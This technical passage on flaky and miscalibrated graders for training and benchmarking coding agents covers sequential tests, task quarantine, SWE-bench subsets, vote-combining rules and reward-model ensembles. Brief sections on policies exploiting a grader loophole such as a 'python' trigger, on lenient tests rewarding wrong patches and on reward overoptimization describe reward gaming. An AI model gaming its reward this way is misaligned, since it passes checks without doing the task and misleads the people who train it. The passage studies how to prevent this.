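The team chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, for example 1% and 10% for a reference solution. After each grading, it updates a score comparing how well the two rates fit the results. A failure is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.30. A pass is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.095. For about a 5% risk of each kind of wrong decision, the team rejects the task when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and accepts it when the score falls to −2.94.

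With these limits, the team can accept the task after 31 passes in a row, or reject it after two failures within the first 19 gradings. If the task fails only once, the team needs 56 passes to accept it. The test takes roughly 40 gradings on average for a task with a 1% failure rate and roughly 25 for one with a 10% rate. A test with a fixed number of gradings would need 61 to keep both risks below 5%.

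Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of trials by 78% in experiments with agents. But the savings depend on the chosen rates, and Bhardwaj's worked example overstates them. It gives an average of 34 trials to detect a drop in an agent's success rate from 90% to 80%, while Bhardwaj's own equations give about 54.

Recalculating an ordinary confidence interval after every grading, and stopping once it looks good, leads to more wrong decisions than the stated confidence level suggests. The sequential test's limits account for repeated checks. The test still assumes that gradings are independent, so two failures during one short network outage could cause it to reject a stable task.

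AgentAssay adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases where the interval includes the required pass rate. If a team requires a pass rate of at least 99%, the 95% Wilson interval clears that threshold only after 381 passes in a row. At that threshold, a small audit can only show that a task is unstable or be inconclusive.

### Which outputs to regrade

Teams often start by grading the reference solution. It should always pass, so any failure is a false fail. A useful second check is to grade the unmodified repository, which should always fail, so that any pass is a false pass. Ding and colleagues required both checks to give the right verdict three times, and 113 of 120 tasks met this condition.

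A grader that gives the reference solution the same verdict on every run may still change its verdict on the policy's outputs. A policy's patch may run closer to the time limit, contain a race condition or call a part of the program that the reference solution never calls.

In the study by Ding and colleagues, two patches that the benchmark had accepted failed intermittently with the same kind of crash as the Teleport reference solution. One patch was for the same Teleport task. The other was for a task whose reference solution passed the required checks, so a filter based on the reference would have admitted that task. That reference solution may have had the same fault, since a few runs can easily miss a rare crash.

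Statistical software provides clearer evidence that flakiness depends on the program under test. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) ran 200 repetitions of each test, which pairs a statistical model with a property that its results should have. The check that the estimated distribution has a single peak was flaky for two of the models. The paper concludes that flakiness depended more on the model than on the property, and that complex models were more prone to it. In a training environment, the property corresponds to the grader's test and the model to the policy's output.

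A team should therefore regrade actual policy outputs, including both passes and failures. On a task that the policy solves 2% of the time, a random sample of 100 rollouts contains only about two successes. The team can sample passes more heavily, but it must then weight the results by how often passes and failures occur in training. It should also draw a new sample from time to time, because the outputs change as the policy learns.

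### Which conditions to vary

Repeating a grading under identical conditions cannot reveal variation caused by the conditions. To separate this variation from the rest, the Python study divided 200 runs in the same test order into ten batches of 20. Each batch ran without interruption on one machine, and the batches were hours apart on different machines. Of all the flaky tests, 28% changed their verdict only between batches, so 20 consecutive runs would have made them look stable. A typical cause was a failure to install a software package, which affected every run in the batch. The study also cites earlier work in which 100 local reruns reproduced the flakiness of only 44 of 315 tests that had been flaky in automated testing.

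Gradings within a batch also carry less information than independent ones. If *m* gradings share a batch and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective number of gradings is about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ten batches of 20 and a correlation of 0.2 within each batch, 200 gradings give about as much information as 42 independent ones. If all 200 pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 7% rather than 1.5%. Kim and colleagues warn that their own estimates may have the same problem because runs on a shared computing cluster can be correlated.

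Load is another condition to vary. *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023) reports running tests 300 times under each of 16 combinations of processor, memory, disk and network limits. The available resources affected nearly half of the flaky tests. Kim and colleagues first ran more tests in parallel than Qiskit's developers normally do, and saw less flakiness when they ran fewer at once.

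Test order can change how often a test fails even when it doesn't fully determine the result. Lam and colleagues had enough data to compare orders for 98 flaky tests, and 70 of them had significantly different failure rates in different orders. One test, which had to finish within 1.5 seconds, failed 39% of the time when run alone but 11% of the time in its suite, because earlier tests had often triggered a compiler that made the code faster. Its failure rate in the suite ranged from 0% to 20% depending on the order. Running tests alone can also hide flakiness, since 57 of the study's 107 flaky tests never gave mixed results in 4,000 isolated runs. The researchers recommend running many orders a few times each rather than a few orders many times.

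Random seeds and software images need similar treatment. Fixing the seed hides any failure that occurs only with other seeds. Rebuilding an image can change its software versions. When Ding and colleagues repeated their 1,929 evaluations with rebuilt images, the majority verdict changed in 16. Rerunning with the original images had exposed only two unstable evaluations. They did not isolate the causes.

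The team should vary the test conditions according to what it wants to know. To estimate the noise in training, it should audit the grader on the same machines and under the same load as the training run, with the same test order and rules for reusing containers. If training always runs the tests in one order, shuffling them in the audit may overstate the noise. To find hidden faults, the team should shuffle the tests, change the seeds and restrict the resources. A failure under these conditions shows which test needs attention but not how often it will fail in training.

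Double grading can also run during training. If the system regrades a random 1% of rollouts through its normal queue after a random delay of up to a day, the sample will include the real mix of machines and loads. With 10,000 rollouts a day, this gives 100 pairs of verdicts. At a normal disagreement rate of 1%, the team would expect one disagreement a day, so six or more in a day would be a strong sign that something had changed.

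## Quarantining unstable tasks in code-agent training sets and benchmarks

Training teams quarantine most unstable tasks before training starts by running each candidate task a few times and discarding those whose results vary. Three runs is a common choice and catches tasks that fail often, but even a task with a high flake rate can produce three matching verdicts. Unstable tasks that pass this check can be hard to notice later, because filters that select tasks with mixed results tend to keep them.

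### How a repository task is built

Many training tasks for coding agents come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A typical pipeline selects accepted pull requests that resolve a reported issue and change the project's tests. It splits each one into a test patch and a reference patch, which contains the fix. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix.

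Two groups of tests then determine the reward. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied, so they show whether the agent resolved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch, so they show whether the agent broke something else. The agent's patch normally has to pass every test in both groups.

*SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) sorts tests by comparing their results across three versions of each repository: the original code, the original code with the new tests, and the complete pull request, which adds the fix. When the second version doesn't build because the new tests call functions that don't exist yet, the pipeline treats the pull request as a new feature and uses the added tests that pass in the third version as its fail-to-pass tests.

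A flaky test unrelated to the issue can be mislabeled as fail-to-pass if it happens to fail before the fix and pass after it. If the pipeline finds no other fail-to-pass test, it admits a task that an agent can usually pass without changing anything. If a test fails at random with probability *f*, the probability of mislabeling it with one run before the fix and one after is *f*(1 − *f*). The table shows how extra runs change this probability if the test must fail every time before the fix and pass every time after it.

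| Runs before the fix | Runs after the fix | Test fails 5% of the time | Test fails 20% of the time | Test fails 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.8% | 16% | 25% |
| 1 | 4 | 4.1% | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Repeating only the runs with the reference patch does little to catch tests that rarely fail, since they would usually pass those runs. Repeating the runs on the old code is much more effective. Mislabeling is also more likely in large test suites. If ten independent tests each fail 5% of the time, running them once on the old code and once with the patch mislabels at least one of them 38% of the time.

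### Stability checks in published pipelines

SWE-Bench++ checks the environment and the tests separately. Wang and colleagues build each environment three times and keep the task only if it starts correctly every time. They then run the reference patch three times in separate containers and require identical test results. Of 28,513 tasks with a working environment, 11,133 passed the quality checks. The same stage also removed tasks with unclear issues and tasks that strong models had failed because of faulty tools or infrastructure, so the 61% removed were not all flaky.

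Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of 1,319 recent Python tasks in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*. They repeat the whole validation several times, including the runs on the old code, and keep only tasks with consistent results. They also restrict Python's package installer to package versions that existed when the old code was written, since newer versions often break old projects.

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) use a lighter check in *SWE-rebench V2*, a much larger set of more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages. They run the full test suite once before the fix and once after it, and rerun the installation procedure to confirm that it still works. They describe no repeated runs of individual tasks to look for flakiness.

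Other parts of their pipeline do reduce variation. They store each project's dependencies in its container image, so tests need no downloads at runtime. They also prefer structured test reports to printed output, because in languages such as Scala the printed names and order of tests can change between runs. A language model labels each task with known problems, such as tests that require a function name missing from the issue, but none of the seven labels covers flaky tests.

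*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-checked 21,099 tasks from three published collections, including SWE-rebench V2. It rejected 15.3% of them because the task would not run or its tests did not distinguish the old code from the fixed code. Like the SWE-Bench++ figure, this rate combines several kinds of failure. The three-run check by Ding and colleagues removed about 6% of their tasks.

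### The filter in Counterfactual Rollout Replay

Li and colleagues give a discard rate for the stability check alone and describe what they did about the remaining noise. Their method, Counterfactual Rollout Replay, depends heavily on stable environments. It selects up to four steps in a rollout, restores the environment to its state at each one, and makes the policy take a different action there. The policy then continues to the end and receives a new reward. The advantage of the original action is

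*A* = *R*(original rollout) − *R*(alternative rollout)

which is 1 if only the original succeeds, −1 if only the alternative succeeds, and 0 otherwise. A grading error in either rollout therefore changes the credit that the action receives. If both rollouts end in correct patches that each fail 5% of gradings, the difference is wrongly nonzero 9.5% of the time.

The admission filter ran each candidate's reference patch three times under varied seeds and test orders. It removed 166 of 2,438 candidates (6.8%) from SWE-Gym, a collection of Python repository tasks, and 9.4% of candidates from the original SWE-rebench. The final training set had 2,272 tasks from SWE-Gym and 1,200 from SWE-rebench. Both collections were already public, so a team that downloads a released training set may still need to run its own stability check.

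Li and colleagues also controlled what the environments could fetch from outside. During training, packages are installed from a private mirror that stores the exact version and contents of each package from the day the task was admitted. For tests that make web requests, they recorded the requests and responses while running the reference patch, and they replay the responses during training. If a request doesn't match a recorded one in method, address and content, the system reports an error and they exclude the task.

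Recorded responses remove the randomness of a live server, but they tie the task to the way the reference patch behaves. A correct patch might make a different valid request, for which no response was recorded. Li and colleagues accepted some noise in the reward that remained after all these measures, because certain tests search for files and depend on the order in which the file system lists them.

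#### What happened when they added noise

Li and colleagues then tested how well their method tolerates imperfect replay. During training, they replaced the outputs of a chosen share of replayed steps with outputs sampled from earlier reruns. They trained one model per setting, with a single seed, for 48 hours on an H100 GPU. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved.

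| Share of replayed steps with resampled outputs | One alternative per selected step | Average of two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

Ordinary GRPO scored 33.4% with the same budget, so the method kept some of its advantage at every noise level. The drop from 36.2% to 34.8% is weak evidence that noise hurt performance, because it amounts to seven of the 500 tasks. In a separate comparison with the same budget, scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds, so two single runs would often differ by about a point by chance.

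Averaging two alternatives gained 0.4 to 0.6 points at the same noise level, but most of this gain was probably not recovery from noise. Averaging gained 0.4 points with no added noise and 0.6 points at the 10% level, a difference of one task out of 500. It also required twice as many alternative rollouts per original rollout.

The test also does not show how much an unreliable grader would hurt training, because it changed the outputs that the policy saw during replay and did not flip the final verdicts. Resampling has no effect when a command gives the same output on every rerun, so the share of steps that changed may have been well below 10%.

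### Dropping the task, dropping the test or repairing the cause

The simplest response to an unstable task is to discard it. A team can also keep the task and either exclude the flaky test from the reward or fix the cause of the flakiness. The right choice depends mostly on what the test contributes to the task.

Leaving out a flaky test makes most sense when it is one of many pass-to-pass tests, because the task keeps its main check and loses only a little protection against accidental damage. A repository often supplies many tasks, so one flaky test can affect all of them. Pandas alone accounts for 737 of the SWE-Gym candidates. Kim and colleagues matched tests across software releases by full name, and a training team could do the same to exclude a flaky test from every task that contains it.

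The team should usually keep running the excluded test but ignore its result, because later tests may depend on something it leaves behind. Further runs also provide evidence of whether the test has become stable. However, ignoring the result doesn't help if the fault stops the whole test run, as the Teleport crash did.

If the flaky test is the task's only fail-to-pass test, the team has to repair it or drop the task, because the remaining tests would accept the old code. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), which uses a language model to loosen overly strict tests, offers a useful standard for checking a changed test suite. It accepts the new version only if at least one evaluation test still fails on the old code, the reference patch passes every test, and patches that resolved the original task still resolve it.

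The last condition matters only when someone rewrites a test, since removing a test cannot make a passing patch fail. The greater danger after a removal is that wrong patches start to pass, which a team can check by regrading patches it knows are wrong.

Some repairs only make a test's errors consistent. Many of the tasks that Li and colleagues discarded depended on the order of items in a set. If a team sets Python's hash seed to a constant, the reference patch gets the same verdict every time. But a correct patch that produces a different order may now fail every time, and regrading will no longer reveal the problem. Rewriting the test to ignore the order is better. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) notes that developers sometimes restrict a test to specific environments, which carries a similar risk if correct behaviour differs between them.

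Repairing a rare failure can take many runs, because an engineer first has to see it happen. *FlakyGuard* (2025), which describes an automatic repair system tested at Uber, ran each flaky test 1,000 times to capture a failure, with a race-condition detector turned on to vary the order in which parts of the program ran. Repairing a shared fault, such as a missing package mirror, is usually more useful than repairing a single test, because it may fix many tasks at once.

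#### When to readmit a task

A flaky test that looks stable on a new machine may still fail on the old one. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) tried to reproduce the flakiness that an earlier large study had found in 137 tests. It ran the tests on different hardware, both normally and with the machine under stress. Only 62 (45%) changed their verdict, and 61 gave the same verdict in all 100 runs.

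A team should readmit a task only after testing it under the conditions in which it failed, including the same machines, load and test order. The number of clean runs required should depend on the earlier failure rate, for example 14 for a test that failed 20% of the time and 59 for one that failed 5%. If the team never found the cause, it has weaker grounds for readmitting the task, because the failure may return when the load next changes.

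The Shaker results also suggest that teams should not copy each other's quarantine lists. A list made on one cluster can exclude tasks that would be stable on another and miss tasks that would be unstable there. It is more useful as a guide to which tasks to test first.

#### Keeping versions of the task set

Each change to the quarantine list creates a different training set, so a team needs to record which version a run used. Suppose a policy passes 50% of attempts across 2,000 tasks, and the team removes 100 unstable tasks with a pass rate of 20%. The average pass rate rises to 51.6% even though the policy has not changed. To compare results before and after the change, the team should calculate both pass rates on the tasks that remain.

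The record should include the excluded tests, the reasons for excluding them and the exact container images. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) identifies each image by its digest, a code calculated from the image's contents. A digest always refers to the same image, whereas a version label can later point to a rebuilt one, and Ding and colleagues found that rebuilding an image can change verdicts.

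### What quarantine removes from training

A stability filter can discard few tasks overall but still remove a large share of one kind. Suppose 100 of 2,000 candidate tasks involve concurrency, and the filter rejects 40% of those but only 5% of the others. The overall discard rate is 6.75%, about the same as for SWE-Gym, but concurrency tasks fall from 5% to 3.2% of the set.

The results from Li and colleagues do not show that concurrency tasks are discarded most often. Most of the SWE-Gym discards came from set order, hash seeds and time zones, and the researchers did not report discards by repository. There is still good reason to expect such a pattern, because concurrency caused most of the repaired flaky tests in the Rust study, and tests that use networks or clocks depend on conditions outside the code. The 166 discarded tasks are about as many as the projects conan, hydra and bokeh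 contribute together, so uneven losses could remove a large share of a smaller project's tasks.

Selection rules can also remove network tasks before any stability check. Badertdinov and colleagues include only projects that run in a single container, which leaves out many systems that need several services or an external database. An agent trained on these tasks gets little practice with communication failures between services.

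The filter is especially likely to reject issues about intermittent bugs. Consider a race condition that makes a test fail in 30% of runs on the old code. A single run before the fix has a 70% chance of passing, in which case the pipeline finds no fail-to-pass test and rejects the task. A pipeline that requires three failures in a row would keep only 2.7% of such tasks. Yet the bug is real, and the agent is supposed to fix the variation it causes. If the test were rewritten to repeat the operation 20 times, and the repetitions were independent, it would fail on the old code in 99.9% of runs and the task could stay.

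The effect of this narrowing on the trained model is unknown. Li and colleagues used the filtered tasks for every method in their main comparison, and Badertdinov and colleagues did not train agents on differently filtered versions of their data. A team can at least count the discarded tasks by cause and project, and prioritize repairing tasks from categories that the filter has sharply reduced.

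### Subsets of SWE-bench Verified

Evaluators also exclude benchmark tasks that do not work on their systems. Epoch AI reports scores on 484 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified* because the other 16 do not run reliably on its infrastructure. Typical causes are tests that need network access and code that is incompatible with the specified packages. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5 used 477 tasks and Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 489. Liu and colleagues used 483. Of the 17 tasks they left out, nine need network access and two fail even with the reference patch applied.

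Anthropic later fixed the problems and used all 500 tasks, which suggests that many of these exclusions were due more to the evaluator's system than to permanent defects in the tasks.

Excluding tasks can change a model's score by more than many reported differences between models. A model that solves 360 of 477 tasks scores 75.5%. On all 500 tasks, it would score 72.0% if it failed the other 23 and 76.6% if it solved them all. The larger gap, 3.5 percentage points, exceeds the standard deviation between repeated runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on this benchmark.

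Excluding tasks can make a benchmark score more or less accurate. If a task fails for every patch because the evaluator's containers have no network access, excluding it removes a false failure and makes the score more accurate. If the excluded tasks are just harder than average, the score becomes too high. Readers can't tell from the size of the remaining subset which has happened.

Two subsets of similar size may also contain different tasks. Subsets of 477 and 484 tasks have between 461 and 477 in common. A fair comparison needs per-task results, so that readers can recalculate both scores on the shared tasks. The evaluator should also settle the task list before seeing any model's results. Otherwise, they may look harder for faults in the tasks that a favoured model failed.

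Excluding tasks can also change a benchmark's makeup. *Audit the Scaffold* left out all Django and SymPy tasks because its evaluator worked only with the testing tool pytest. These two projects supply 306 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the same rule would remove 61% of that benchmark for reasons unrelated to task quality.

### Flaky tests and consistently wrong tests

A stability check cannot find tests that consistently reject correct work. OpenAI's audits suggest that such tests are common in well-known benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and that the 500 selected problems still contained faults.

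The 2026 audit examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. *OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified* (Moen, 2026) reports that the model had attempted each one 64 times. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose problems that its model had trouble with.

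An earlier review by Epoch AI estimated a lower error rate for the benchmark, about 6%. Epoch AI manually checked 40 of the problems that none of the five leading systems at the time could solve, judged 14 of them invalid, and applied that rate to all the unsolved problems. OpenAI's sample was larger and included problems that a model solved some of the time, so the two results are compatible.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a better alternative, but its later audit found faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. One of the four types of fault was tests that enforce a specific implementation. The reference patch passes such tests on every run, so the task looks stable.

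A filter for unstable tasks has to check that the reference patch passes, as well as that repeated runs agree. *Audit the Scaffold* applied the known correct patches to 50 SWE-bench tasks, and 23 of them failed consistently, mostly because of errors in the paper's own evaluator. A filter that checked only for agreement between runs would have admitted all 23.

Tests can also be consistently too lenient. To check the 17,861 tasks that had passed their execution test, Liu and colleagues had a language model write plausible but wrong patches from the issue descriptions and run them through the training grader. A wrong patch earned the full reward on 5,351 tasks (30%). This is several times the share of tasks that Li and colleagues discarded for instability, although the two teams studied different collections and Liu and colleagues relied partly on a model's judgment.

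Consistently wrong tests need different remedies from flaky ones. If a test requires something reasonable that the issue never mentions, a team can add the requirement to the issue. Liu and colleagues did this for 1,233 tasks, and Wang and colleagues added similar hints. If a test is too lenient, the team has to strengthen it. In controlled comparisons, Liu and colleagues found that strengthening weak tests improved performance on held-out tasks, even though the model appeared to master fewer training tasks.

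## Combining several gradings into one reward

After a team quarantines its worst tasks, some outputs will still get different verdicts when regraded. The team can grade each output several times and combine the verdicts, but a badly chosen rule for combining them makes the reward less accurate than a single grading. The right rule depends mainly on whether the grader tends to fail correct outputs or pass incorrect ones.

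### The rules and their formulas

Suppose a team independently grades a fixed output *k* times, and each grading passes with probability *q*. The simplest rule sets the reward to the mean, which is the share of gradings that passed. The expected reward is *q*, the same as for one grading, but the variance falls from *q*(1 − *q*) to *q*(1 − *q*)/*k*.

The other rules return a pass or a fail. Under a majority rule with an odd number of gradings, the output passes with probability

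Σ C(*k*, *j*) · *q*ʲ(1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every *j* greater than *k*/2

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* gradings out of *k*. For three gradings this equals 3*q*² − 2*q*³. If all the gradings must pass, a rule also known as worst-of-*k*, the probability is *q*ᵏ. If any one of them may pass, which amounts to retrying after a failure, the probability is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

A team can also stop grading once the verdict is settled, which reduces the number of gradings without changing the reward. With a majority of three, the third grading matters only if the first two disagree, so the expected number of gradings is 2 + 2*q*(1 − *q*). Worst-of-*k* can stop at the first failure, after (1 − *q*ᵏ)/(1 − *q*) gradings on average. Retrying stops at the first pass, after (1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ)/*q* gradings on average.

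Calculating the mean requires all *k* gradings. If a team allowed up to three gradings but stopped at the first pass and averaged the verdicts so far, an output with *q* = 0.5 would earn 0.67 on average instead of 0.5.

The table compares the rules for *k* = 3 when correct outputs have *q* = 0.9 and incorrect ones have *q* = 0.1. The last column assumes that there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs and that grading stops early where the rule allows it.

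| Rule | Average reward, correct output | Average reward, incorrect output | *J* | Expected gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grading | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 3 |
| Majority | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.944 | 2.18 |
| All must pass | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.728 | 1.91 |
| Any may pass | 0.999 | 0.271 | 0.728 | 1.91 |

When the two error rates are equal, requiring all three gradings to pass gives a lower *J* than a single grading, and so does requiring only one to pass. If both rates start at 10%, each of these rules nearly eliminates one kind of error but raises the other to 27%, while a majority vote reduces both.

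Taking the mean leaves the average signal unchanged but makes it less noisy, so *J* understates its benefit. The advantage gap that Rad and colleagues derived accounts for both signal and noise by dividing *J* by the standard deviation of the reward. When half the outputs are correct, the gap is 1.51 for the two extreme rules, 1.60 for one grading, 1.84 for the mean, 1.89 for the majority and 2 for a perfect grader.

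The mean has a drawback in GRPO, however. If eight outputs are all correct and seven earn 1 while the eighth earns 2/3, dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had earned 0. Such uneven groups are also more common with the mean. If every output has *q* = 0.9, the rewards in a group of eight differ 57% of the time with one grading, 92% with the mean of three, and 20% with the majority of three. The mean therefore works best when the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

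The team can keep grading until passes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse, instead of fixing *k* in advance. This is a simple case of the sequential test described earlier. With *q* = 0.9 and 0.1, it gives the right verdict 98.8% of the time after an average of 2.4 gradings. It is more accurate than the majority of three and uses about a quarter of a grading more.

### Choosing a rule by the type of error

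Graders that run tests often produce more false fails than false passes. A correct patch fails if any one of many tests malfunctions, whereas an incorrect patch usually breaks a particular test every time and is accepted only if that test passes by mistake. The next table keeps *q* = 0.9 for correct outputs but lowers it to 0.01 for incorrect ones. Its last column gives the advantage gap on a hard task that the policy solves 2% of the time. With a perfect grader, that gap would be 7.1.

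| Rule | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | *J* | Expected gradings, half of outputs correct | Advantage gap at a 2% solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grading | 10% | 1% | 0.890 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 0.972 | 2.10 | 7.0 |
| All three must pass | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 0.729 | 1.86 | 6.1 |
| Any of three may pass | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.969 | 2.04 | 4.5 |
| Any of two may pass | 1% | 2.0% | 0.970 | 1.55 | 5.0 |

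Retrying now nearly matches the majority vote, and a single retry does so with about three quarters as many gradings. A second retry is not worthwhile, because it adds slightly more false passes than the false fails it removes. Retrying takes the fewest gradings when the policy usually succeeds, since most outputs then pass the first time. If fewer than about 47% of the outputs are correct, allowing two retries takes more gradings than the majority vote.

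On the hard task, incorrect outputs outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1, so retrying is worse than grading once, even though its *J* is higher. If the team kept only passing outputs for fine-tuning, 65% of them would be correct with one grading, 41% with up to two retries and 99% with the majority.

Gupta and Joshi list this as an open disagreement, with some researchers advising teams to put precision first and others advising them to maximise *J*. By the arithmetic above, precision matters more on tasks that the policy rarely solves, and *J* is an adequate guide when the policy solves about half of its tasks.

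Retrying suits large test suites, such as the earlier example of 200 tests that together reject a correct patch in 18% of gradings. Retrying the whole suite once lowers that rate to about 3%. Rerunning only the failed tests lowers it to about 0.02%, but order-dependent tests may behave differently when run without the rest of the suite.

Retrying also removes much of the accidental reward for speed. With up to two retries, the 8-second program from the earlier example passes 99% of the time under normal load instead of 77%, provided that the load is independent each time. If three gradings must all pass, the program succeeds only 46% of the time, and the accidental reward for speed more than doubles.

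The second grading can also come from a different grader. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which consults a small language model only when a rule-based answer checker rejects an answer. TinyV raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. It corrects rejections caused by an answer's format, which rerunning the same rule would only repeat. But any wrong answer the small model accepts becomes a false pass, and TinyV's false-pass rate is unreported.

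Retrying is safest when the grader almost never passes an incorrect output by accident. *JURY-RL* (2026) makes several attempts to verify an answer with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and accepts the answer if any attempt succeeds. Lean will not accept an invalid proof, but the answer must first be translated into a formal statement, and the translation can be wrong. More attempts increase the chance that a wrong translation produces a provable statement. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for a pipeline of this type.

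### Outputs that work half the time

The rules differ most for a program that works on half of its runs, perhaps because of a race condition.

| Rule, *k* = 3 | Average reward at *q* = 0.5 | Average reward at *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Majority | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| All must pass | 0.125 | 0.729 |
| Any may pass | 0.875 | 0.999 |

Taking the majority does not stabilise the reward at *q* = 0.5, where the combined verdict is still a coin toss. The mean has the same expected value and a third of the variance.

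If the program itself is unreliable, retrying hides the fault. A patch that works nine times in ten would earn almost as much as a sound one, so the reward would give the policy little incentive to fix the bug. Requiring three passes lowers the patch's average reward to 0.73, which strengthens that incentive. But if the patch is sound and the machine is at fault, the same rule lowers the reward for a correct patch. The team cannot tell the two cases apart from the verdicts alone, so it has to decide which it considers more likely or repeat the test on a known good patch.

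The choice of rule could also determine whether a policy learns to exploit a loophole. Egashira and colleagues found that models stopped exploiting the "python" trigger when it worked only half the time. If a failed grading could be retried up to twice, such a trigger would succeed 87.5% of the time. If all three gradings had to pass, a trigger that works 80% of the time would succeed only 51% of the time. Nobody has tested this prediction in training, and it assumes that the grader makes a fresh random choice each time.

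### Strict rules for mathematical proofs

Language models that grade proofs tend to overlook errors. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue for rejecting a proof if any one of several checks finds a flaw. They found that grading under this rule improved steadily with more checks, whereas majority voting made almost no difference.

Majority voting fails because it pushes each output towards the verdict it already gets more often. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of spotting a subtle flaw, so the flawed proof has *q* = 0.7, and a correct proof has *q* = 0.98. One check gives *J* = 0.28. A majority of three passes the flawed proof 78% of the time and lowers *J* to 0.21. If all of eight checks must pass a proof, the flawed one gets through 6% of the time and the correct one 85%, so *J* = 0.79.

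Huang and colleagues' best-performing version checks the whole proof first, then progressively smaller parts. In tests with GPT-5-mini on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems, it lowered the false-pass rate from about 34% to 18% but raised the false-fail rate from 8% to 15%. Part of the improvement may come from the closer reading rather than the strict rule.

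Some of the extra false fails probably came from mistakes in the human grades. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but human graders had passed. In 10 cases the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed, in 6 it had found a minor one, and in 4 its objection was unfounded. With the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were unfounded. A strict rule needs a grader that rarely raises unfounded objections.

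*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared the rules on the same benchmark, using one verdict from each of three inexpensive models that were also given a reference solution. Under the majority rule, 74% of accepted proofs were correct and 91% of correct proofs were accepted. Under unanimity, the figures were 86% and 78%. These results imply that unanimity cut the false-pass rate from about 16% to 7% but lowered *J* from 0.75 to 0.71.

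Unanimity tied with the other combinations in agreement with human graders on 600 proofs not used to explore the rules, although Grayzel had predicted it would agree most often. But it was the most repeatable. Over four runs on 200 proofs, its agreement with human graders had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, compared with just over 2 points for the two less stable single judges.

Several systems accept an answer only if every grading accepts it. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies this rule to eight checks of each proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applies it to repeated runs and treats the number of runs as adjustable, since adding runs reduces false passes but increases false fails.

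*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof the lowest score from several analyses, but first checks whether the verifier invented the flaws it reported. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and a second step decides by majority vote whether each reported flaw is real. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw survives, it gets full marks. Otherwise the researchers discard the proof or send it to a human expert. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training the verifier. The model that wrote the proofs got its reward directly from the verifier's score.

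### Reward-model ensembles

The strict rule has a precedent in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns to predict people's preferences and then scores the policy's outputs. With enough training, a policy can raise the predicted score while its outputs get worse, a problem known as overoptimization. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent it by training five reward models and combining their scores in three ways:

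- the mean of the scores;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus λ times the variance between the models, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, taking the lowest score is the same as requiring every grading to pass. The variance penalty gives a reward between the mean and the lowest score. If two of three gradings pass and λ is 0.5, the reward is 0.67 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.56.

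The researchers treated a larger reward model as the true judge and flipped 25% of the preference labels to simulate disagreement between people. When they used the ensembles to select the best of many outputs, all three rules raised the final true score by up to about 75% over the average single model. The mean still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the two conservative rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization and, with a small KL penalty, prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance considerably.

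*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later kept the two conservative rules and dropped the mean. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that ensembles take extra memory and computation even when each member is a small adaptation of one shared model, and proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model instead.

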